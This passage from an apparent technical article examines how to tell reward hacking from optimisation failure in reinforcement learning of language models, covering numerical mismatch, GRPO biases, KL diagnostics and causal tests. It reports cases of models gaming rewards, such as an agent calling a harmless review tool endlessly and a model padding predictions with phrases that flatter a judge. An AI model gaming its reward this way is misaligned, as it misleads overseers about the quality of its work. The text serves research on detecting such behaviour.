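A stray token also damages the text after it, because the model chooses each token based on the earlier ones. If a word fragment appears in the middle of an equation, the model has to continue from a kind of text it has rarely seen. The LongCat team describes a feedback loop in which unlikely tokens enter the training data, training makes them more likely, and the sampler then produces more of them. The damage is worst in long answers, where errors have more room to accumulate.

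The team saw this while training on questions about images. The policy's entropy (its randomness) and the mismatch rose together, and noisy, garbled tokens appeared in the answers. The gradient norm, which measures the overall size of an update, also surged. The reward fell last. Because entropy and mismatch rose together, the log doesn't show which set off the other. A more random policy draws unlikely tokens more often, which may increase the mismatch between the two programs, so the influence could easily run both ways.

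Averages can hide the problem. The logarithm of 0.025 is about −3.7. Spread over an answer of 1,000 tokens, that shifts the average log ratio by only 0.0037, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.996. *LongCat-Next* reports that some corrections at the level of whole answers can fail for this reason. Other forms of reweighting merely delayed the rise in entropy by a few steps. (That makes some sense, as reweighting changes how much a garbled token counts in the update, but the token stays in the answer and still disrupts whatever follows.)

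The team stabilised training by discarding every answer that contained a badly mismatched token or had unusually high entropy. That result fits an optimisation failure, but discarding garbled answers would also stop a policy that was earning reward from them. The fall in reward is better evidence that the policy wasn't being rewarded for garbled answers.

In other runs, the reward starts to fall before the gradient norm spikes. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports GRPO runs with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. When the two programs matched exactly, the training reward stayed around 0.93. When they didn't, and the trainer computed both probabilities in the ratio, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665. The gradient norm spiked only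 after the early decline had begun, and the estimated KL divergence between the updated and the old policy stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps. An engineer who watched only those two quantities would have missed the start of the decline.

Putting the sampler's probability into the ratio didn't stop the reward from falling either, though it fell only to about 0.4. The paper's explanation is that the gradient improves the model as the trainer computes it, and some of that improvement doesn't carry over to the sampler. To check this, the researchers tested whether tokens became more likely after appearing in good answers and less likely after appearing in bad ones. During the first ten steps of training on school maths, 17.3% of the tokens moved the wrong way, compared with none when the two programs matched.

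The paper says the optimiser here exploits "numerical artifacts". This use of "exploit" differs from exploiting a reward, because the model that writes the answers scores worse even on the proxy reward.

### Does finer arithmetic prevent the collapse?

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, reduced the rounding errors without changing the reward. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit number format that can represent very large and very small numbers but rounds coarsely. The next number after 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses more of them for precision, so the next number after 1 is about 1.00098, a step one-eighth the size.

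The researchers wanted a test that any working algorithm should pass. They sampled 40 answers to each question in MATH, a set of competition problems, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They kept the 1,460 questions that the model got right between 20% and 80% of the time. The model could solve all of these questions, so training on them with a working algorithm should bring its accuracy on them close to 100%. They ran the test in two software frameworks, VeRL and Oat.

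| Method | Format | Peak training accuracy | Collapsed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% (VeRL), 84% (Oat) | Yes |
| GRPO, reweighting each token | BF16 | 82% (VeRL), 88% (Oat) | Yes |
| GRPO, reweighting whole answers | BF16 | 95% | No |
| Plain policy gradient with importance ratio | FP16 | About 99% | No |

The last row changes the algorithm as well as the format, but the other algorithms did almost equally well in FP16. So on this test the collapse vanished even though the questions and reward stayed the same. Reward hacking is a poor explanation for that, because the reward was for correct answers and the share of correct answers fell in the runs that collapsed.

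An experiment by Qi and colleagues suggests that the instability comes from the mismatch between the trainer and the sampler, rather than from BF16 being too coarse for learning from small gradients. They kept the trainer in BF16 and ran only the sampler in 32-bit arithmetic. The run became fully stable, although sampling took nearly three times as long. The trainer's gradients were still coarse, so the improvement presumably came from the closer agreement between the two programs.

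The pattern also held for other models. In BF16, OctoThinker-3B, which descends from Llama, became unstable after around 150 steps, and a run that trained only a small set of added weights collapsed after roughly 600. Both stayed stable in FP16. A 14-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, also learned better in FP16.

The experiment measured accuracy, not whether the text was readable, so by itself it shows that rounding can ruin a policy's performance but not that rounding produces gibberish. LongCat's garbled answers connect rounding to gibberish, though they come from a different model and lack the same control.

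Papers differ on whether rounding is the root of the problem. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch grew before each collapse, until one program gave some tokens a probability near 1 and the other gave them one near 0. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch depends on how training is going, and that it gets worse as the gradients get noisier and is suppressed by smaller updates. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* instead treats the numerical part of the mismatch as roughly constant. In its account, the part that grows with the updates is the lag between the trainer's weights and the slightly older weights the sampler uses.

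The same paper reports tests of PPO with deliberately added errors. PPO did not collapse with out-of-date weights, but it did under quantisation, which rounds a model's numbers more coarsely, and with artificial noise in the weights. Artificial noise is not biased towards any kind of answer, so a collapse that follows from it is a very clear case of optimisation failure.

### Training examples that are too much alike

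A poor choice of training examples can cause a collapse even when the arithmetic is sound. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen team, 2026) describes a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an AI agent, for example what a terminal will print after a command. The training data came from recordings of agents at work, which averaged about 13 turns. Any turn could serve as a training example, with the history up to that point as the prompt and the environment's next response as the target.

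When the team took several turns from the same recording, the prompts shared a long opening, and training collapsed quickly. Using exactly one turn per recording solved the problem. This changed the examples but not the scoring, so a flaw in the reward is an unlikely cause.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* relates the collapse to the "Echo Trap" from earlier work on agents, in which rewards stop varying and the policy degenerates. A loss of variation could do harm by amplifying noise in the scores. Suppose that four answers are equally good but a noisy judge scores them 20.1, 19.9, 20.1 and 19.9. The standard deviation is 0.1, so a method that divides by it, as GRPO does, gives these answers advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The model then learns from the judge's noise as strongly as it would from real differences in quality. Shared openings could make this worse, because updates from near-identical prompts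 may push the model in the same direction instead of averaging out. The paper doesn't test this mechanism, and other explanations are possible.

### When the loss favours long wrong answers

An update can also be accurate and stable while following a loss that differs from the reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias of this kind in GRPO that may make wrong answers progressively longer.

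The cause is that GRPO, in its original form, averages the token losses within each answer, so the longer a wrong answer is, the less each of its tokens is penalised. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token's share is −0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens and −0.001 when it has 1,000.

For example, suppose a hard problem takes 1,000 tokens to solve. Currently, 10% of the model's answers are correct solutions, 80% are wrong answers of 100 tokens, and 10% are wrong answers that loop for 1,000 tokens. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is 0.1. Subtracting this average from each reward gives the advantages, and dividing each advantage by the answer's length gives the weight of the whole answer in the loss.

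| Kind of answer | Share | Advantage | Advantage / length | New share without division | New share with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 10% | +0.9 | +0.0009 | 23% | 39% |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 80% | −0.1 | −0.0010 | 68% | 47% |
| Loop, 1,000 tokens | 10% | −0.1 | −0.0001 | 8.5% | 14% |

The last two columns apply one large step of the idealised update, which multiplies each share by an exponential and rescales the total to 100%. The step size is 1 without the division and 1,000 with it, to make up for the smaller weights. Loops become rarer without the division but more common with it, because the loss then pushes the short wrong answers down much harder than the loops. This happens even though the loops score no better than the short wrong answers and worse than the correct ones.

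In this toy model, the loops eventually become less common as correct answers come to dominate. A real model may improve more slowly, which would give the loops more time to spread. If no answer is ever correct, all the advantages are zero, so the bias has no effect.

The loops are an optimisation failure rather than exploitation in the strict sense, because they spread through a wrong update and earn the policy no proxy reward. They could reasonably be called "exploitation of the effective objective", though. If the average reward b stays fixed, the update follows the gradient of the average of (r − b)/length. A loop scores −0.0001 on that quantity and a short wrong answer scores −0.001, so the loop is better on the effective objective. But the usual remedy for exploitation, a more accurate reward, wouldn't help here, because the reward in the example is already perfect.

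The length bias can't explain the collapses that Qi and colleagues saw in BF16, because they used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by response length.

### Mixed causes

A run can have both a flawed reward and faulty updates. The Qwen-AgentWorld team, for example, also encountered reward hacking. Its model learned to put phrases like "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without improving the predictions. The team treated this as a separate problem from the collapse, with separate fixes. In other runs, one problem could lead to the other.

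Instability can make a policy produce text that the reward model scores wrongly. If stray tokens garble the answers, the reward model must score a kind of text that was rare in its training data, and it may overrate some of it. If it does, training makes that text more common, even though the reward did not cause the garbling initially.

Reward hacking can also destabilise training. Once a policy has settled on a phrase that the reward overrates, its answers all score about the same, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation of those scores magnifies the remaining noise.

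The way developers code the KL penalty can contribute to either problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, analyse the version that GRPO uses. In the standard version, the pull back towards the reference model ρ is proportional to log(π/ρ), which keeps growing as the policy moves away. In GRPO's version the pull is 1 − ρ/π, which never exceeds 1. In the earlier example of a gibberish answer with a proxy reward of 3 and a plain answer with a reward of 1, the standard penalty with β = 0.1 was enough to make the plain answer win. GRPO's version takes only about 0.1 off each, so the gibberish wins by 2.9 to 0.9. (This treats each answer as a single unit, as the paper does. GRPO applies the penalty token by token, which makes the difference smaller.)

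That would allow exploitation. When the policy makes a token much rarer than the reference model does, the same formula produces too strong a pull. If the reference probability is 0.25 and the policy's is 0.001, the standard pull is about −5.5 and GRPO's is −249. One such token can cause an explosive update.

### A slide-making model that stopped making slides

*Learning to Present* (Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) reports a run in which a badly designed reward and a collapse occurred together. The run used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to make business presentations by calling software tools. After 200 training steps, the model completed 95.8% of 48 test assignments, with an average quality score of 0.724, close to the 0.794 of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. After 300 steps, it completed none. It took two useful actions, then spent the remaining 33 turns calling `review_deck`,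 a tool for looking over the slides. By step 1,000, it called `review_deck` on all 35 turns and made no slides.

The environment gave a bonus of 0.01 for every successful action, and `review_deck` always counted as successful, even with nothing to review. So 35 pointless calls earned 0.35. The tools that did useful work could fail, and failure reduced the reward.

The training reward rose from about −0.95 in the first 100 steps to about −0.1 after step 400, while the quality of the slides fell to zero. This pattern is typical when a policy exploits its reward. Kumar and Arunachalam also describe it as mode collapse, meaning that the policy narrowed to a single action. But a working optimiser also narrows to one action once that action scores best, so the narrowing is not evidence that the updates were broken.

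The bonus may not have been the main problem. Successful `review_deck` calls appear in the training log at 0.000 rather than 0.01, whereas a call that failed to execute scored −1, so avoiding the penalty affected the reward far more than earning the bonus.

The optimiser's settings made the problem worse. Kumar and Arunachalam sampled only two answers per prompt, and with two answers GRPO turns any difference in reward into advantages of +1 and −1, so a harmless call beats a failed slide by as much as a good slide beats a harmless call. If more than half the attempts at a slide fail, the update favours the harmless call, however high the reward for a good slide. The loss was also divided by length, so a short successful call was reinforced more per token than a long one. There was no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.

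The flawed reward probably determined the direction in which the policy changed, and these settings probably made it easier for the policy to change that way. Kumar and Arunachalam blame the missing KL penalty, the reward and the group size of two. They didn't repeat the run changing one of these at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The training reward in this run never collapsed, which made the exploitation easy to recognise. If the updates had later become unstable, the reward would have dropped, and someone looking at the end of the curve could have mistaken the whole episode for an optimisation failure. This sequence may have occurred in the larger Gemma run by Fu and colleagues, where the proxy reward rose while the answers got worse, and then the reward collapsed too.

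A reward curve that falls from the start doesn't rule out exploitation. Suppose normal answers score 1, answers with an overrated phrase score 3, and garbled answers score −2. At first every answer is normal, so the average is 1. Later, 10% of the answers contain the phrase and 20% are garbled, and the average falls to 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.6. But answers with the phrase still score 2 points more than normal ones, and training is making them more common. Only scoring the two kinds of degenerate text separately would reveal the exploitation.

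## What can likelihood under the reference model show?

A developer has to find each kind of degenerate text before scoring it separately, but a large run produces far more answers than anyone can read. The reference model can help with the search, because training probably introduced any text that is now likely under the policy but very unlikely under the reference model.

### The per-token log ratio

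For each token y_t in an answer, the *per-token log ratio* compares the two models' probabilities, given the prompt x and the earlier tokens y_<t:

ℓ_t = log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log ρ(y_t | x, y_<t).

If the policy π gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model ρ gives it 0.05, the log ratio is log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Adding up the log ratios of all the tokens in an answer y to a prompt x gives log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)), the quantity in the KL penalty. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert estimates the KL divergence by sampling many answers from the policy, summing each answer's token log probabilities under both models, subtracting the reference model's sum from the policy's, and averaging the differences.

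According to Lambert, a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. But the average KL doesn't show which text is responsible. In Ziegler's sentiment experiments with human labellers, for example, the target was 10 nats and answers had 24 tokens. An average of 10 nats could mean that every answer shifted slightly, by about 0.4 nats per token, or that one answer in 22 is gibberish at 9 nats per token while the rest have hardly changed. The per-token values show which of these happened.

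The same software should compute both probabilities. Otherwise, a mismatch like LongCat's, where two programs assigned probabilities of 0.4 and 0.01 to the same token, produces a log ratio of 3.7 before any training. Some recent recipes use no reference model during training, including those Lambert mentions for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3. Anyone who kept the original weights can still use them to score saved answers.

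### Why gibberish stands out and loops don't

This hypothetical example uses two strings of seven tokens each, "egg bright the seven lovely instantly the" and "Put the egg in the water." The policy writes the second one repeatedly. It gives every token in both strings a probability of 0.95, and the reference model's typical probabilities are as follows.

| Text | Probability per token under ρ | Log ratio per token | Sum over seven tokens |
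|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 64 |
| Loop, first copy | 0.30 | 1.15 | 8.1 |
| Loop, second copy | 0.60 | 0.46 | 3.2 |
| Loop, third copy | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| Loop, fourth copy | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The log ratio for four copies of the loop adds up to about 12 nats. If later copies are as predictable as the fourth, the total for a hundred copies is also about 12 nats, or 0.017 per token. A good answer of 150 tokens whose wording has shifted by 0.1 nats per token would total 15 nats. A developer who sorted answers by total or average log ratio would find the gibberish at the top and the hundred-copy loop below ordinary text.

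The numbers are invented, but language models do assign increasing probability to text as it repeats. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) calls this the self-reinforcement effect and credits it to Holtzman and colleagues (2020) and Xu and colleagues (2022). Holtzman's team had drawn wide attention to the repetitive text that models produce when they generate only their most probable continuations. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a model's input, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating sentences ten times also made them much more probable in every model tested, including versions of Meta's OPT with 125 million to 30 billion parameters.

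Fluent loops are the hardest to detect by likelihood. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that sentences with a higher initial probability also reach a higher probability after repetition. Repetition raises the probability of random-token sentences less, so repeated nonsense should remain unlikely through more repetitions than a repeated fluent sentence.

Newer models show the same effect. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied open reasoning models on problems from AIME, a school maths contest. When OpenThinker3-1.5B always chose its most probable next token, 30% of its answers looped. Its predictions looked fairly normal at the start of a loop and became more confident as the text repeated. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) also found that probabilities rose and entropy fell, both in loops that arose naturally and in loops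 the researchers prompted. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) gives related evidence from speech. Researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it hadn't occurred, and the more times they inserted it, the more often two speech models repeated it.

A small amount of repetitive text in the training data may contribute to the effect. Pipis and colleagues trained a small model to find paths through graphs. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the model became almost certain to continue any loop it had been in for a while. Without those examples, the probability of continuing a loop stayed roughly constant.

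Entering a loop can also add little to the log ratio. The training paths in the same experiments moved towards the goal 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. At a junction with five exits, a model that hasn't learned which exit is right gives each a probability of about 0.7/5 = 0.14, so returning to the start, at 0.3, is the most probable move. A policy that always returned to the start from there would add only log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, to the log ratio with that move. Reinforcement learning that only makes a model's most probable moves more probable could therefore push it into loops even without a reward for looping, and the log ratio would show little sign of it.

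Counting repeats is a better way to find loops than measuring likelihood. Pipis and colleagues classified an answer as looping if the same 30-item sequence occurred at least 20 times. The likelihood of mixed-language text probably falls between that of gibberish and that of loops, because a German word is unlikely after an English clause but less so after another German word.

The log ratio can also be small for gibberish. If the policy gives each stray token a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.0001, the log ratio is only 2.3, because the text is improbable under both models. It therefore helps to check log ρ on its own as well. The policy's own probability is a weak clue to the cause. A policy that has learned to write an overrated phrase gives that phrase a high probability, whereas a policy damaged by noisy updates may produce tokens to which it gives a low probability.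 But unstable training can also leave a policy giving a few bad tokens very high probability, so high probability doesn't establish exploitation.

### How much reward can a given KL buy?

The log ratio can also be used to compare a policy's gain in proxy reward with how far it has moved from the reference model. For a given KL divergence from the reference model, there is a limit to how much proxy reward any policy can get.

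For one prompt, the objective with a KL penalty is the average, over answers drawn from π, of

r(y) − β log( π(y) / ρ(y) ).

As mentioned earlier, the best policy for this objective is the reference model reweighted by an exponential of the reward. To prove it, write that policy as

π\*(y) = ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is again the total. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π\*(y)/ρ(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels ρ and leaves

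β log Z − β KL(π, π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π\* is the best policy for that β. Lambert, who gives the same derivation, calls π\* the "reward-tilted reference".

The formula also makes a prediction about individual answers. For two answers to the same prompt, the best policy satisfies

log ratio of y₁ − log ratio of y₂ = ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β.

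With β = 0.1, the seven tokens of gibberish in the table, at 64 nats, would have to score 6.4 points more than an answer with a log ratio of zero. If they score *less*, the policy isn't anywhere near the best one for that reward, and something else has pushed it towards gibberish. The loop would need only 1.2 extra points, however many copies it contained, so even a small flaw in the reward model could pay for it. (A real policy won't satisfy the equation exactly, and with β = 0 the equation makes no prediction.)

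Each value of β has its own best policy. Plotting the average reward and KL of these policies gives a curve of the highest reward attainable at each KL. The curve starts at the reference model, where KL is zero, and rises less and less steeply. Its slope at each point is β, so at the point for β = 0.1, another nat of KL adds about 0.1 points of reward. No policy can lie above the curve, because it would have more reward than some π\* at the same KL, and so a higher value of the objective, which the derivation rules out.

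### How far does real training fall short of the curve?

Ziegler and colleagues estimated the curve without reinforcement learning for a 124-million-parameter model on the sentiment task, where a classifier provided the reward. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each one by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. With β = 1, for example, a continuation with a reward of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a reward of 0. The weighted average reward approximates the reward of the best policy. The same weights give the KL, which is the weighted average reward divided by β, minus the logarithm of the average weight.

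They then compared policies trained with PPO against this curve. After 2 million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the PPO policies were still significantly below it. Longer training largely closed the gap, so a run can lie well below the curve because it hasn't finished training.

The estimate works only close to the reference model, because the sample has to contain some of the answers that the best policy would write. That takes roughly e^KL samples, or about 22,000 at 10 nats and nearly 500 million at 20. Ziegler and colleagues report that their policies kept earning more reward at larger KL, where estimating the curve by sampling was impractical. Severe gibberish is much further from the reference model. If each of 24 tokens contributes 9 nats, the total is 216 nats, and no feasible sample from the reference model would contain the answer. Scoring such text directly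 is much more practical than estimating the curve.

### Comparing what different runs get for their KL

Exploitation and optimisation failure both increase the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, but only exploitation raises the proxy reward much. Suppose that 96% of the reference model's answers are normal and score 0, 2% contain an overrated phrase and score 3, and 2% are garbled and score −1. The average reward is 0.04. The table compares three runs that have the same KL divergence from this reference model.

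| Run | Answers with the phrase | Garbled answers | KL | Average reward | Best possible reward at this KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 50% | 1% | 1.27 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Optimisation failure | 1% | 50% | 1.27 | −0.47 | 1.49 |
| Undertrained | 20% | 1.6% | 1.27 | 0.58 | 1.49 |

In the first two runs, the share of one kind of answer has risen from 2% to 50%, which costs

0.5 log(0.5/0.02) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.98) = 1.27 nats.

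The KL is identical because it depends only on probabilities. Only the reward shows that one run improved as it moved away from the reference model, while the other got worse.

In the undertrained run, the overrated phrase accounts for only 0.30 nats. The other 0.97 comes from wording changes that don't affect the score, which can happen when early updates are noisy. If this run continues with a working optimiser, it should move towards the curve. The failed run may not recover, and its reward is already below the starting point, which is a stronger warning sign than being below the curve.

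The distance from the curve still doesn't identify the cause. A useful departure can lie just as close to the curve as exploitation, and neutral drift, which increases KL without changing the reward, can look like the early part of an undertrained run. An optimisation failure that produces repetitive loops will have a smaller KL than one that produces gibberish, so a modest KL doesn't rule out failure when the answers are repetitive.

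A run with a bug may even use its KL very efficiently to increase its effective objective and still lie far below the curve for the proxy reward.

### Looking inside the reward model instead

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual answers without using token probabilities. A reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, and computes a score from them. Their version, InfoRM, uses an *information bottleneck*, which compresses the representation to 128 or 256 numbers with some random noise. It is trained to predict which of two answers people preferred, with a penalty for keeping any other information about the answers.

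The researchers then collect representations of answers from the model before reinforcement learning, and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The covariance matrix describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. A new answer with representation s gets a *Mahalanobis distance*:

D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ).

For a single number, this distance is how many standard deviations it lies from the mean. For several numbers, the distance also accounts for correlations, so an unusual combination of ordinary values can be far from the mean. If the original answers follow a multivariate normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a natural cut-off. For 128 numbers, a typical original answer lies at a distance of about 11.3, and only 1% lie beyond about 13. Miao and colleagues flag answers beyond such a cut-off as reward hacking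 and use the share of flagged answers to measure its severity.

Miao and colleagues tested the method on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (two versions of Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen) and on prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled some of the answers as hacked, and these had much larger distances than the other answers. The share of flagged answers stayed low early in training and rose sharply later. Simpler distance measures separated the two groups poorly. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation weren't a reliable sign of the answers that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked. They present the separation mostly in plots, so it's hard to say how many hacked answers a given cut-off would miss or how many normal ones it would wrongly flag.

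The method could help with loops, because it doesn't depend on how predictable each token is. GPT-4 checked for three things, which were severe repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question. Text with either of the last two problems can be completely fluent. In one example, an answer about unusual Christmas traditions ends with a long string of good wishes, and the reference model would presumably assign a fairly high likelihood to much of it.

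But the experiments don't show that the method can distinguish exploitation from an optimisation failure. GPT-4 was given only the prompt and the answer, with instructions that defined hacking by what the answer looked like. A loop caused by faulty updates would therefore get the same label as a loop that the reward model overrated. Miao and colleagues also found that, with an ordinary reward model, GPT-4 chose the answers less and less often late in training. This decline fits exploitation if the proxy reward was rising at the time, but on its own it fits an optimisation failure equally well.

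InfoRM is also a reward model. If its encoder gives an abnormal answer an ordinary representation, the distance will be small and the answer will pass as normal. A useful answer could also be flagged only because it is unlike anything the original model wrote.

A researcher could test this directly by training one policy on a reward with a known flaw and damaging another by adding random noise to its weights. Both would probably produce many outliers. If they did, the method would be measuring how unusual the answers had become, whatever the cause.

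## Which experiments isolate the cause?

Reward and degenerate text can increase together without one causing the other. To find the cause, a researcher can change one part of the scoring or training, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the degenerate text changes.

| Intervention | What changes | What stays fixed | Result that implicates the reward | Result that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
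| Edit one answer | The degenerate passage | Prompt, reward, rest of the answer | Adding the passage raises the score, removing it lowers the score | The score stays the same or moves the other way |
| Best-of-n | Selection by reward replaces training | Reference model, prompt, reward | Winning answers are more degenerate than average | Winners are no more degenerate (weak evidence) |
| Replace the reward | The reward | Starting model, prompts, optimiser | The degenerate text disappears or changes form | The same text spreads under unrelated rewards |
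| Random or constant rewards | The information in the reward | Starting model, prompts, optimiser | The text spreads only under the real reward | The text spreads just as fast |
| Change the numerics | Number format or software | Reward, prompts, starting model | The text still spreads and still gains reward | The collapse disappears |
| Compare with the model before RL | Whether RL has happened | Prompts, sampling settings, judge | New degenerate answers score higher than the old answers | The text was already as common |

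In practice, most of these interventions change slightly more than intended.

### Editing one answer

The cheapest test needs no training. Besides cutting the loop out of a looping answer and scoring it again, as suggested earlier, a developer can paste the loop into a normal answer to the same prompt and score that too. If cutting usually lowers the score and pasting usually raises it, the reward favours the loop itself. For mixed-language text, the repair is a translation. (This is a different test from forcing the model to write in one language, which can also change its reasoning.)

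Cutting a loop also makes the answer shorter, so the test needs a control. Suppose a looping answer scores 2.4 and the repaired version scores 1.6. If cutting an equally long stretch of ordinary text instead lowers the score to 1.7, length explains most of the difference.

If removing the degenerate text leaves the score unchanged, the reward may still have reinforced that text, because policy-gradient methods spread credit over the whole answer. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a run that combined an automatic check of the final answer with a process reward model, which scores each step of the working. Until step 360, the wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than the correct ones, and training went well. Then long, highly repetitive answers that the checker marked "correct" became common, and training collapsed within five updates. A check of only the final answer would presumably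 give these answers the same score with the repetition cut out, but the updates reinforced the repetition because it came with a correct result.

The process reward model could have penalised the repetition, but its training data contained no such patterns. Scoring edited answers with each part of the reward separately would show whether this model only failed to penalise the repetition or also rewarded it.

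### Picking the best of many samples

In best-of-n sampling, the reference model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't update the model, so a broken optimiser can't affect the result.

Suppose 2% of the reference model's answers loop, and n = 64. If the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer loops, about 2% of the winners will loop. If every looping answer scores higher than every normal one, the winner will loop whenever at least one of the 64 answers does, which has probability 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%.

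A negative result is much weaker evidence, because best-of-n can only select text that the reference model already writes. If each sample has probability p of containing an exploit, the exploit appears at least once in n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million exploit and a thousand samples, that is about 0.1%.

Training can reach much rarer text than best-of-n can, because it gets there gradually. In a simple example, each answer has 24 words, the reference model picks an overrated word 1% of the time at each position, and each overrated word adds one point to the reward. The probability that all 24 words are overrated is 10⁻⁴⁸, so best-of-n has practically no chance of finding such an answer. The best of a thousand answers typically contains about three overrated words and may still be readable. But with the idealised update from earlier and η = 0.1, 100 training steps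 multiply the odds of an overrated word at each position by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Each position then has a 99.6% chance of containing an overrated word, and about 90% of answers contain only overrated words.

Best-of-n also stays close to the reference model, with a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for a thousand samples. Matching the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues targeted in their sentiment experiments would take about 60,000 samples. So developers should look for milder signs among the winners as well as complete gibberish. In the example, three overrated words instead of the usual 0.24 would already be a warning.

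Training can miss an exploit too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, notes that a policy can't exploit a flaw if it never produces the text that triggers it. The review cites an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it, unlike Qwen models of similar size. Best-of-n results from one model may therefore not carry over to another, even with the same reward.

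### Ranking answers before training

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, combined a similar ranking of untrained answers with interventions on the training itself. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes answers, and a teacher model assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. If the student gave a token probability S and the teacher gives it T, the token's advantage is

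log T − log S.

The teacher's log-probability acts as the proxy reward, and the second term keeps the student's output varied.

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. Training ran for 100 rounds of 256 answers each, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer and a very weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001). The table gives results on three years of AIME problems.

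| Model | Accuracy | Mean length in tokens | Answers that hit the limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Accuracy rose even as the text degenerated, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. Only 0.6% of the trained student's answers finished before the limit, so at least 4.8 of the 5.4 percentage points came from answers that contained the correct result and then ran on until they reached the limit.

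The training loss converged smoothly. It also did so in a run with a different teacher and student, where accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1% without severe repetition. Smooth convergence is evidence against an unstable optimiser, but it doesn't show that the teacher favoured loops.

To test that, Cui and colleagues took answers that the student had written before training, ranked them by average teacher advantage, and divided them into tenths. In the healthy pair, answers with higher advantage were correct more often and were closer in length to the teacher's. In the collapsed pair, correctness was near zero even in the top tenth, while length, truncation and severe repetition increased with advantage. One answer in the top tenth was almost entirely "T 10", repeated 2,043 times. Another repeated ".slfwith" more than 2,000 times and stopped before the limit, so severe repetition didn't depend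 on truncation.

The teacher almost never writes such text itself, but the formula suggests why it can still score the text highly. For an ordinary token, the student's probability might be 0.5 and the teacher's 0.3, which gives an advantage of −0.51. Well into a loop, where the text becomes highly predictable, the probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.97, which gives an advantage of only −0.01. Averaged over thousands of tokens, a loop therefore scores close to zero, while a normal answer scores well below zero.

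Cui and colleagues then ran two interventions with the same teacher, training data and optimiser settings. In one, they masked answers that hit the length limit or failed, so they didn't contribute to the updates. The student began to degenerate but recovered. Its average accuracy on four sets of problems was 13.24%, compared with 10.16% without masking. Masking also raised average accuracy with two larger teachers, by 2.58 percentage points for one but only 0.51 for the other. In the second case, the student did worse on two of the four sets.

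The other intervention started from a version of the student that had already trained on worked solutions and rarely wrote the pathological answers. This student never collapsed, and it reached 16.38%.

This design supports a causal claim. The researchers measured the teacher's preference before the first update, so the collapse can't have caused it. The preference predicted which text would spread, and the healthy pair showed the opposite preference. Removing the pathological answers from the updates reversed the degeneration, although the teacher still scored answers in the same way. By contrast, the LongCat team stabilised its run by discarding garbled answers but had not measured whether the reward favoured them.

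The evidence still has gaps. Masking left only about 10% of the answers contributing to the updates, so gentler training could explain part of the recovery. Masking a random 90% of the answers would test this. The cleaner student was also better at maths from the start, a difference that Cui and colleagues count as part of the intervention.

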